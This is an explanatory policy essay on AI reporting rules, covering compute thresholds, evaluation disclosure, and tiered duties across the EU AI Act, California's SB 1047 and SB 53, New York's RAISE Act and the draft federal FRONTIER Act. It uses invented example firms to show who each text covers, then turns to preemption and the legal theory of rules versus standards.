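# Reporting rules for AI compute and evaluations: drafting them in advance and applying them evenly

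## What a reporting rule for AI developers contains

A reporting rule for AI developers is a legal duty to give a government office or the public certain facts about AI models and the companies that build them. Most of these facts concern how much computing power a company used to make a model and how the model did in tests, especially tests of dangerous skills such as breaking into computer systems. The European Union and California have such rules in force, but the United States as a whole does not. According to a CNA explainer from September 2026, a company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear federal obligation to disclose it unless it involves a data breach, affects investors or harms consumers.

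Regulators want to compare AI developers that have little in common. Some own their data centres and design their own chips, while others rent chips by the hour. They also differ in whether they sell subscriptions or give their models away. Without a reporting rule, they report different things in different ways. The findings in California's 2025 law, SB 53, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces, call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because some developers' voluntary reports fell short. Developers want to know in advance what the government will require, because training a large model takes months and they cannot later recover figures they didn't log. An advance-specified rule makes this possible by fixing its definitions, its numbers and the contents of the report before the conduct it governs.

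### Why lawmakers count arithmetic

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The arithmetic this takes is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single multiplication. A model's training compute is the total arithmetic that went into making it, as the rule in question defines it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second, is a separate quantity, but the two are easy to confuse. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) describe a well-known legal threshold of 10^26 as operations per second, when it is a total. A chip that sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need almost 8,000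 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months.

Lawmakers care about this total because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers increase training compute, data and the number of weights together. The model's practical abilities also improve, but sometimes in jumps. Early models in the development of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, got almost nothing right on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance rose well above chance. Compute therefore predicts dangerous skills only roughly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* sets out other, practical advantages of using it. Every model needs compute to train, developers estimate the amount for their own budgets before training starts, and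 regulators can check it afterwards against a data centre's billing records. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could see which companies were gathering the resources to scale up, and prepare in advance.

Training compute has since become a less reliable guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better with more inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047, the California bill with the 10^26 threshold that the governor vetoed that month. Toby Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the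 hypothetical example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that might perform like one trained with 10^27 if its inference compute were scaled up ten-thousandfold.

Several writers therefore give compute a modest role. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the governor requested around the time of the veto, conclude that a compute line works best, if at all, as an easy first screen for developers who may deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise keeps it only as a screen at the training stage. That seems right, but a first screen must not miss many such developers, and a compute line would have missed o1-mini. False alarms matter less, because the closer look clears them up.

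An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people attack the model to find where its safeguards fail. Evaluations measure danger more directly than compute does, but using their results to decide which models a law covers creates two problems. First, Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute before training but learns evaluation results only after development, so a duty to take care during training cannot depend on a test score. Second, and arguably worse, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a bad result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to run the test. A workable division is to let compute help decide who reports and to put the evaluations in the report.

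### The six parts of a rule

For reports of accidents, Bommasani and colleagues list four things that a rule must specify: the events, the information about them, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. A rule about compute and tests starts from a quantity instead of an event. Its drafter must also define how to count that quantity and where the line lies, and somebody has to check the count. An invented rule, at its shortest, could read like this:

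| Part | Sentence of the invented rule |
|---|---|
| Whom it covers | "This rule covers any company that trains a general-purpose AI model, and treats the company and its affiliates as one." |
| What it counts | "Training compute means all operations that go into the model before its release, including fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data." |
| The threshold | "Duties begin when a model's training compute exceeds 5 × 10^25 FLOP." |
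| What the report contains | "The report states the training compute and, for each evaluation, the score, the number of attempts and the tools that the model could use." |
| When and to whom it goes | "The company sends the report to the Registry thirty days before release and publishes a summary on the day of release." |
| Who checks it | "An auditor whom the Registry appoints compares the reported figures with the company's computing logs." |

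A trigger is the test that decides whether the rule applies to a developer. It can be model-based, using a property of the model such as its training compute, as the invented rule does, or entity-based, using a property of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer an entity-based trigger. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that companies at the frontier change more slowly than models do, and that some dangers, such as a stolen algorithm or a saboteur on the staff, are not tied to any particular model.

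Bommasani and colleagues warn that generic company measures like head count would miss a small firm with a powerful model, such as China's DeepSeek, and catch a giant in another industry that is only experimenting with AI. This objection applies less to spending on AI research. A high spending threshold would exempt the giant, though it could still miss a developer that spends little. Legislators can also combine tests of the company and the model, as California has done. They have not agreed on a name for the models they want to cover. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* contrasts the "dual-use foundation models" of a former US executive order with the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

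The counting sentence can determine whether a developer must report. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, the main run over a broad mass of data, and another 1.5 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training. Under the invented definition, the total is 5.5 × 10^25 and the developer must report. Many published estimates include only the final pre-training run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Counted that way, the total is 4 × 10^25 and the developer does not have to report.

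A threshold is a number above which a duty applies. Most risks vary continuously, as Bommasani and colleagues remark, so a model at 4.9 × 10^25 FLOP is hardly safer than one at 5.1 × 10^25. The cost to the developer does change abruptly. Such a jump in cost on crossing a threshold is a notch, and it gives firms a reason to stay just below the line. They need not build a weaker model to do it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit unsettled questions of counting, and *Beyond Training* relays four technical routes from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing ones, expanding a model, or moving effort into inference. Tiered duties, which grow in steps with the size of the model or the firm, replace one tall notch with several short ones. (How firms respond to notches in practice is a question for the record in finance and employment.)

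A report can cover more than compute and evaluation scores. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) groups the possible requirements into notice before a large training run, information about physical and computer security, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and safety test results. Each may need its own schedule and recipient. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Developers must publish reports on new models on their own websites.

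Existing rules are weakest on verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no regime has an independent technical means of verifying reported compute or confirming that a developer has disclosed all its relevant training runs. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the California law relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions for compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reads the same law more favorably, as empowering government to verify companies' claims, but also calls for the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Enforcement is a separate gap. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data, has no clear path to enforcement.

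By December 2026, the main federal bills differed on who should do the checking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verification organisations. The White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

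### Three meanings of even treatment

Treating AI companies evenly can mean giving every developer identical duties. It can also mean applying the same definitions to everyone but requiring bigger developers to report more, or setting duties so that each developer spends about the same share of its resources on complying.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have each trained a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Alder has annual revenue of $20 billion, while Birch has $40 million and investor funding. A full report, including outside testing, costs $2 million. If both must file one, Alder pays 0.01% of its revenue and Birch pays 5%. If the rule keeps the same definitions but lets companies with revenue below $1 billion file a $200,000 short form, Birch pays 0.5% of its revenue, still fifty times Alder's share. The regulator also learns less about Birch's model than about Alder's, although both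 took the same amount of compute to train. Matching Alder's 0.01% share would mean cutting Birch's reporting costs to $4,000, which would pay for very little reporting, while matching Birch's 0.5% share would mean raising Alder's costs to $100 million.

A test for bioweapons knowledge, for example, costs roughly the same whether the developer is rich or poor. Bommasani and colleagues describe proportionate regulation as obligations that match the risk, which should leave organisations with the resources to comply. Alder and Birch pose the same risk, as measured by compute, but have different resources, so obligations that match the risk won't necessarily leave both able to comply.

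A uniform rule uses the same definitions and counting method for every firm, so the regulator can compare firms. The burden need not be equal, and duties can differ by tier where the drafter can state a reason. California's law roughly follows this approach, with one definition of the models it covers and extra duties for developers with high revenue.

### What evidence exists

Evidence on how reporting rules work comes from very different sources. Statutes and bills show what lawmakers have chosen, while legal theory and forecasts help in judging whether a number written into a rule today will still make sense in a few years. Measurement studies test whether two people counting the same model's compute get the same answer. Published test reports and the first company disclosures show what developers reveal. Evidence on how firms behave around a size threshold comes mostly from finance and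 employment law.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no full before-and-after study of an AI reporting rule. California's law has been in force only since January. EU duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone under them until August 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, said it was too early to assess in detail how the new requirements affect risk management or actual risk. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still saw California as facing design choices, including which companies to cover and how detailed their safety frameworks should be.

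The nearest thing to an impact study is *Studying AI Act Mentions*, by Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026). They searched Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, for material posted up to one month after the fines became possible. Among more than four million repository descriptions, one million discussions and 73 million records of changes, they found a little over 1,500 items that mention the EU's AI Act. Statements about compliance mostly concerned who is responsible for it, and seldom how to achieve it. Some developers declared that the Act did not apply to them because their model was not general-purpose, which shows how much depends on a coverage definition when developers apply it to themselves. The study has limits, since a company can comply with a law without naming it, and the data are a single snapshot of everyone who shares a model on the site,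 not just the few largest developers.

More years of data will be of limited help. A before-and-after comparison needs figures from before the rules, but for training compute and test results, those are largely the figures that reporting rules are meant to produce. There are also only five to ten frontier developers in the United States, by Ball and Ramakrishnan's count, and the major ones were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before the law required it, according to SB 53's findings.

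## Who must report: thresholds in enacted laws and current bills

American lawmakers have largely agreed that reporting rules should apply to developers that use more than 10^26 operations of compute. They have changed their minds several times about how big a developer must be before the heavier duties begin. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, and it has no test of company size. Congress has passed nothing yet, and the leading federal bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has been in committee since July. The table compares the texts as of early December 2026, together with a proposal from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

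| Text | Trigger | Number | Who must report | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Model; computing cluster | Over 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological data); cluster of 10^20 operations per second | Companies developing such models; owners of such clusters | President Biden signed it in October 2023; President Trump rescinded it in January 2025 |
| Commerce Department proposal | Model; computing cluster | Over 10^26 operations; cluster above 10^20 per second | US persons doing this or planning to within six months | September 2024; the department never finished it |
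| California SB 1047 | Model, by compute and cost | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute | Developers, with some duties for compute providers | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Model | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | Providers on the EU market, including some firms that modify a model | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
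| California SB 53 | Model, then company | Over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million annual revenue | Frontier developers; large frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Model, then company | Same two numbers as California | Same two groups as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Model, then company | Over 10^26 operations. Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion. Both over 36 months | Frontier, large and very large frontier developers | In committee since 23 July 2026; a sponsor is rewriting it |
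| Anthropic's proposal | Model and company | Over 10^25 operations, and either over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI research spending | Developers that pass both tests | June 2026 |

Illinois belongs with California and New York. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares state laws with a June 2026 federal draft, lists an Illinois law as awaiting signature. By late July, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from the office of its co-author Rep. Lori Trahan, counted Illinois's SB 315 among the "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" that the bill would displace.

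### The American texts that lapsed

Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold into American policy. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry, to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model." It defined such a model by qualities such as broad training data, at least tens of billions of weights, and a high level of skill at tasks that seriously threaten security. Because such skill shows only after training, the order set interim compute thresholds that would apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The general threshold was 10^26 training operations, which no publicly known model had reached at that point. The threshold for models that learn mainly from biological sequences such as DNA was a thousand times lower.

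The order also required anyone who acquired or possessed a cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and computing power. A company could therefore fall under the order by buying chips, before it had trained anything. The threshold is roughly the peak of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at their usual precision for training. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days, but no real cluster sustains its peak, so a month is more realistic.

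In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making these reports quarterly. A company would have told the bureau about any training run or cluster above the two thresholds that was under way or planned for the next six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. No other federal text has come as close to setting a regular schedule for compute reports. The new administration revoked the order on its first day, before the bureau had finished the rule.

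California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but would have covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud prices when training began. Chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second need about 69 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. At a rental price of $2 an hour, this costs $139 million and the bill would have applied, but at $1 an hour it costs $69 million and the same model would have been exempt. Cheaper chips would therefore have narrowed the bill's coverage year by year without any amendment.

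SB 1047 would also have made anyone who fine-tuned someone else's covered model responsible for the result if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the bill placed obligations on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, while California's later law and New York's bind only developers. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that a rule aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That objection applies to any compute threshold, but a year later he signed a law with the same threshold as SB 1047.

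### How the EU draws its line

The AI Act's duties fall on the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market under their own name, wherever they are based. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. All providers of such models must document them. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and so carries systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate it, secure it and report serious incidents.

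The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 condition or learning that the model will meet it. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the two weeks can start before training does. The provider may argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include the number of business users. The threshold therefore determines whether the provider has to argue against systemic-risk status or the Commission has to argue for it. The American state laws rely on the compute number alone, so a developer at 0.99 × 10^26 is outside them whatever its model can do.

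Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Providers are harder to define in these cases because counting any fine-tuning would give thousands of small firms duties they couldn't carry out, since they know little about how the original developer trained the model, while exempting all modifications would let a company rebuild a model almost entirely and owe nothing.

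This test is workable because it needs only two numbers and has a default for when one is missing. But because the test is relative, a company that starts from a model of 9 × 10^26 FLOP could add 2.9 × 10^26 of its own, nearly three times California's threshold, without becoming a provider in the EU. This is unlikely to happen soon, because the largest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would first have to get much larger.

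### How $100 million became $500 million

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, classifies developers by compute and revenue. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning by the same developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large ones must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers, so the law does little to enforce the reporting duty on smaller ones.

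SB 53 started in early 2025 as a measure to protect whistleblowers at AI companies, and an early text covered any developer that had trained a model with at least $100 million worth of compute at cloud prices. The transparency duties were added over the summer, after the expert report that the governor had requested, and the $500 million revenue test was in place by September. The two figures measure different things, the cost of making a model and a company's revenue from all its business, so the second is not simply a fivefold increase on the first.

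That substitution matters most for a laboratory funded by investors, which may spend several hundred million dollars on a training run while selling almost nothing. The early text would have treated such a laboratory like Google, but the enacted text puts it in the lower tier. In SB 53's findings, the legislature justifies sparing small companies by saying that their models, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose catastrophic risk, and that it can pass further laws then. It doesn't explain why the line is $500 million rather than $300 million or a billion. Its reason is also an odd fit for this line, because any developer in the lower tier has by definition trained a model at the frontier.

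The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. It also covered any model that a company had produced by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a larger one, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments introduced California's $500 million revenue test. She presented the result as a common benchmark for the leading technology states while the federal government lagged. The change was meant to let companies work out once whether they were covered and get the same answer in both states.

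According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Utah's HB 286 would also have set its threshold at 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate.

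### The federal bill as it stands

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released on 4 June 2026. The draft still used California's test for a large developer. In *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Hendrix (2026) expected a $500 million annual revenue threshold to capture OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The draft also had a revenue threshold for ordinary frontier developers, which the state laws lack, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out. The sponsors then collected comments for seven weeks, according to a press release on Capitol Releases, and the bill they introduced on 23 July has a different structure.

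It has three tiers, and each higher tier carries the duties of the ones below. Any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, regardless of revenue. It must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A large frontier developer must also have had gross revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. Developers in this tier must also publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly outside audit and register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce. A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over the same period, and it must hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its precautions are adequate.

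The company test has therefore moved partway back toward spending. The bill's spending threshold is lower than it looks: Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, which sets $1 billion in a single year, would require three times the rate of spending. The bill counts spending on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether it is booked as an expense or an investment, so a company can't get under the threshold simply by changing its accounting. The definition would also count a carmaker's work on driver assistance, for example, but this does no harm because the carmaker would first need a frontier model.

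To fall into the upper tiers, a company must meet both the revenue figure and the spending figure. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold nothing would remain in the bottom tier, with no audit. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* and Quartz (2026) both report that Anthropic's proposal would apply to models above 10^25 operations whose developers either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. It would therefore cover the laboratory with no sales, if its models exceeded the compute threshold. If the company test is meant to identify who can afford an audit, "or" is better than "both", since a firm that can spend $1 billion on research can pay an auditor whether or not it has customers.

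The bill applies its test on the first day of every month over a rolling 36-month window, while California's test applies once a year to the preceding calendar year. The monthly test covers a fast-growing company sooner, and the bill then gives the company 90 days to prepare. The longer window also reduces the effect of a single exceptional quarter. However, a company near the threshold has to keep a running total of revenue and spending for itself and its affiliates.

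The bill before the US House of Representatives has a drafting error in its definition of those affiliates. It defines them by control "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that a parent company owns directly, the most common case. California's definition covers both direct and indirect control. The House bill's sponsors surely meant to do the same, and changing a word or two would fix the error. Otherwise, a wealthy parent could keep its AI laboratory in the bottom tier by owning it directly.

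The bill is being rewritten. On 19 November Trahan released a new section-by-section summary but not the full text, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Neither account mentions a change to the thresholds. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In September he still hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill under the new Democratic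 majorities.

### Four firms

Suppose four companies offer their models in both Europe and the United States.

- Firm A has trained a model with 4 × 10^26 FLOP. It has annual revenue of $20 billion and has spent well over $10 billion on AI in three years.
- Firm B has trained a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. It earned $40 million last year and spent $1.5 billion on AI research, most of it investors' money.
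- Firm C has released an open-weight model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It has revenue of $200 million and modest research spending.
- Firm D has downloaded C's model and modified it with another 2 × 10^24 FLOP. It is small.

| Text | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and Commerce proposal | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| SB 1047 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
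| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes, as large | Yes, lower tier | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as very large | Yes; tier depends on three-year revenue | No | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | Yes, through its spending | No | No |

All of them cover Firm A, and none covers Firm D. The dollar tests matter for Firm B. At $2 per chip-hour, its model cost about $208 million in compute, so SB 1047 would have given it the same duties as A. California today requires much less of B and sets no penalty if it fails to report. B has easily spent enough to count as large under the FRONTIER Act, so its tier depends on what it earned in the two years before last year. If it earned $5 million, its three-year revenue is $45 million and it stays in the bottom tier. If it earned $15 million, the total is $55 million and it needs a safety framework and an annual audit. A regulator can learn nothing about the danger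 of B's model from that $10 million difference in past sales. In practice, the revenue condition would mostly delay these requirements, because B now earns over $3 million a month and would cross the $50 million line within about two months.

Firm C's training compute is four times the European threshold but only 40% of the American one. C must notify the Commission and evaluate its model, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models don't cover those with systemic risk. It can try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception. In the United States, none of these texts requires C to report on the model. That would change if C kept training the same model, because both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add a developer's later fine-tuning to the original run. Another 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP would make C a frontier developer.

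Firm D used 5% as much compute as C did. To become a provider in the EU, it would have to use more than 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly seven times what it used. If D didn't know how much compute C had used, the default threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would apply, and D would still be under it. But D is covered by California's training-data law, AB 2013, which also applies to those who substantially modify a system that Californians can use. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) complains in its guide to the June draft that AB 2013 has no size threshold, so start-ups and open-source developers have to comply along with frontier laboratories.

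Now suppose that D had started from an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP instead. D would still fall outside California's definition, which requires the developer itself to have used, or to intend to use, more than 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer more loosely, as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and that quantity includes the original training run. A lawyer could argue that D's small modification counts as training and that the original developer's compute counts toward D's total. On that reading, anyone who fine-tunes a large enough open-weight model would have to report incidents to the government. The sponsors probably don't intend this, given how much Trahan's office says about sparing start-ups. They could prevent it by copying California's clause or the Commission's one-third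 test.

### Preemption as a ceiling or as a floor

Enacted US laws differ little on who is covered, and California's and New York's give the same result for all four firms. This weakens a common argument for preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, warned at a December panel that states could adopt different definitions of AI products and leave companies uncertain (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA has counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law, on subjects ranging from chatbots to hiring. On thresholds for frontier developers, the states have so far copied one another, though Schruers is right that nothing obliges them to continue.

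The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan states that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Courts would have to decide whether it covers existing state laws, since a duty that California imposed in January 2026 would not be new by the time Congress acted. If they sided with Trahan's office, every American developer would face one set of definitions, and a state could not add a lower compute threshold or a stricter company test.

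A ceiling also leaves a gap while the federal system is being set up. ARI objects that preemption would start at once, with no expiry date, while the market for private verification would take years to build. Under the bill's timetable, safety frameworks and audits fall due a year after enactment at the earliest, and verification of the very large developers starts a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation able to do it. In the meantime, Firm A could be free of California's framework duty and not yet subject to the federal one. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to stand until their federal replacements were ready. That seems an easy fix, and it would add little burden for companies, since they already comply with the state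 laws.

The June draft had a broader clause that, for three years, would have displaced state laws on AI model development. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) judged the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but still net-negative because of that clause. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The July bill would displace state laws on fewer subjects, but with no time limit.

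Trahan's November summary makes the federal act a floor for state laws instead of a ceiling. State laws that protect the public more than the act would survive, while weaker ones would give way. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the problem of who decides whether a state law is "more protective". The thresholds make that hard to decide. Once Firm B passes $50 million, the federal bill is stricter for it than SB 53, because the bill requires a framework and an audit. Another company might have a model of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million of AI spending over three years. California would count it as large and require a safety framework, but the FRONTIER Act would put it in the bottom tier because its spending is $100 million too low. Neither law is more protective overall. A court or an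 agency would have to compare them duty by duty, or perhaps company by company, and companies would not know the answer in advance.

A floor that left both laws standing would be simpler, with each company following whichever is stricter for it. In practice, national companies would then face the strictest state's rules, and firms near a threshold would have the most work to do in determining which rules apply. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, suggested on the same panel that Congress avoid most of this by matching the strongest state protections in the federal law. States would then have little reason to go further. Alternatively, Congress could set how everyone counts compute, revenue and spending, and let states decide what to require above each threshold. Regulators could then compare reports from different states, and states could still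 impose stricter duties.

Firm C would still have to report in the EU but not in the United States, because a single American standard at 10^26 would still be ten times the European threshold. The July bill lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so an American regulator could only widen that gap.

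## Fixing a threshold in advance: the legal argument and the forecasts

The FRONTIER Act's drafters presumably let an official raise the compute threshold because they expected the number to go out of date. Congress could avoid that problem by requiring a report on any "dangerously capable" model instead, and leaving a regulator or a court to decide afterwards which models those were. Lawyers call the number a rule and the vaguer phrase a standard. Legal theorists have offered several reasons to prefer a rule, but AI meets only some of the conditions their arguments depend on.

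### Notice

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller imagines a king called Rex who sets out to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. Among other things, Rex keeps his code secret, rules on last year's disputes with hindsight, and amends the code so often that nobody can plan around it. Fuller's eight requirements are the reverse of these failures. Law should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials should apply it as announced.

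A threshold of 10^26 operations is general, public and prospective. A rule for "dangerously capable" models can also be written in advance, but developers only learn whether it covers their model from test results after training, when it is too late to start logging compute.

Fuller's argument doesn't help to choose the threshold, and his requirement of stability is hard to apply to AI. Companies can't easily plan around a threshold that changes every year, but one that never changes will soon cover the wrong models. Fuller did not treat his requirements as absolute, and he accepted that lawmakers sometimes need a retroactive statute to repair an earlier mistake. The need to give companies notice is therefore a good reason to set a threshold and announce changes well ahead, but not a reason to avoid changing it.

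### When a rule costs less than a standard

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) says that a rule settles what the law requires before people act, while a standard leaves this to be settled afterwards. Settling it in advance is expensive, but the government does it only once. Under a standard, every company pays lawyers to guess what the regulator will decide, and the regulator then has to decide case by case. A rule is therefore cheaper when it will govern many similar cases. A speed limit, for example, is worth setting in advance because it applies to thousands of drivers every day.

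Kaplow's argument depends on the number of cases, which here means models and reports. Each developer produces several, so a precise rule can be worth writing even though Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier AI developers in the United States. Suppose a precise rule costs $10 million to write, in studies and consultation, and $100,000 per model to apply. A standard costs $1 million to write and $1 million per model to apply, mostly in legal advice and argument. The two cost the same at ten models, and after that the rule is cheaper. If eight developers each release two models a year, they reach ten models in about eight months.

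These figures are invented, but they show where the argument is weak for AI. The government has to pay the $10 million again whenever it rewrites the rule from scratch. A rule that lasts five years would govern eighty models and save a lot of money, while one that lasts six months would govern eight and lose money. The argument also holds only if the cases are similar. Arithmetic operations are similar whatever the model is for, but evaluations are much less so. Every new model may now pass a test that separated dangerous models from harmless ones two years ago. Kaplow's reasoning therefore supports a detailed rule for counting compute, but a looser one for deciding which dangers to test for.

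Having only a few large companies to regulate can even be a reason to prefer rules. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, drop Kaplow's assumption that the regulator knows each firm's compliance costs. In their model, a regulator that uses a standard can watch what firms do first, infer their costs, and set a more suitable requirement. Firms that guessed wrong then pay to adjust. However, firms that are large relative to the market will choose their early actions to influence the final requirement, and they cannot influence a rule fixed in advance this way.

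A handful of AI developers could do the same. If a regulator planned to define an adequate compute report by looking at what companies had been filing, the leading companies could file thin reports until those looked normal. Once the rule is fixed, companies can't shift it this way, but they can still lobby while the government is writing it.

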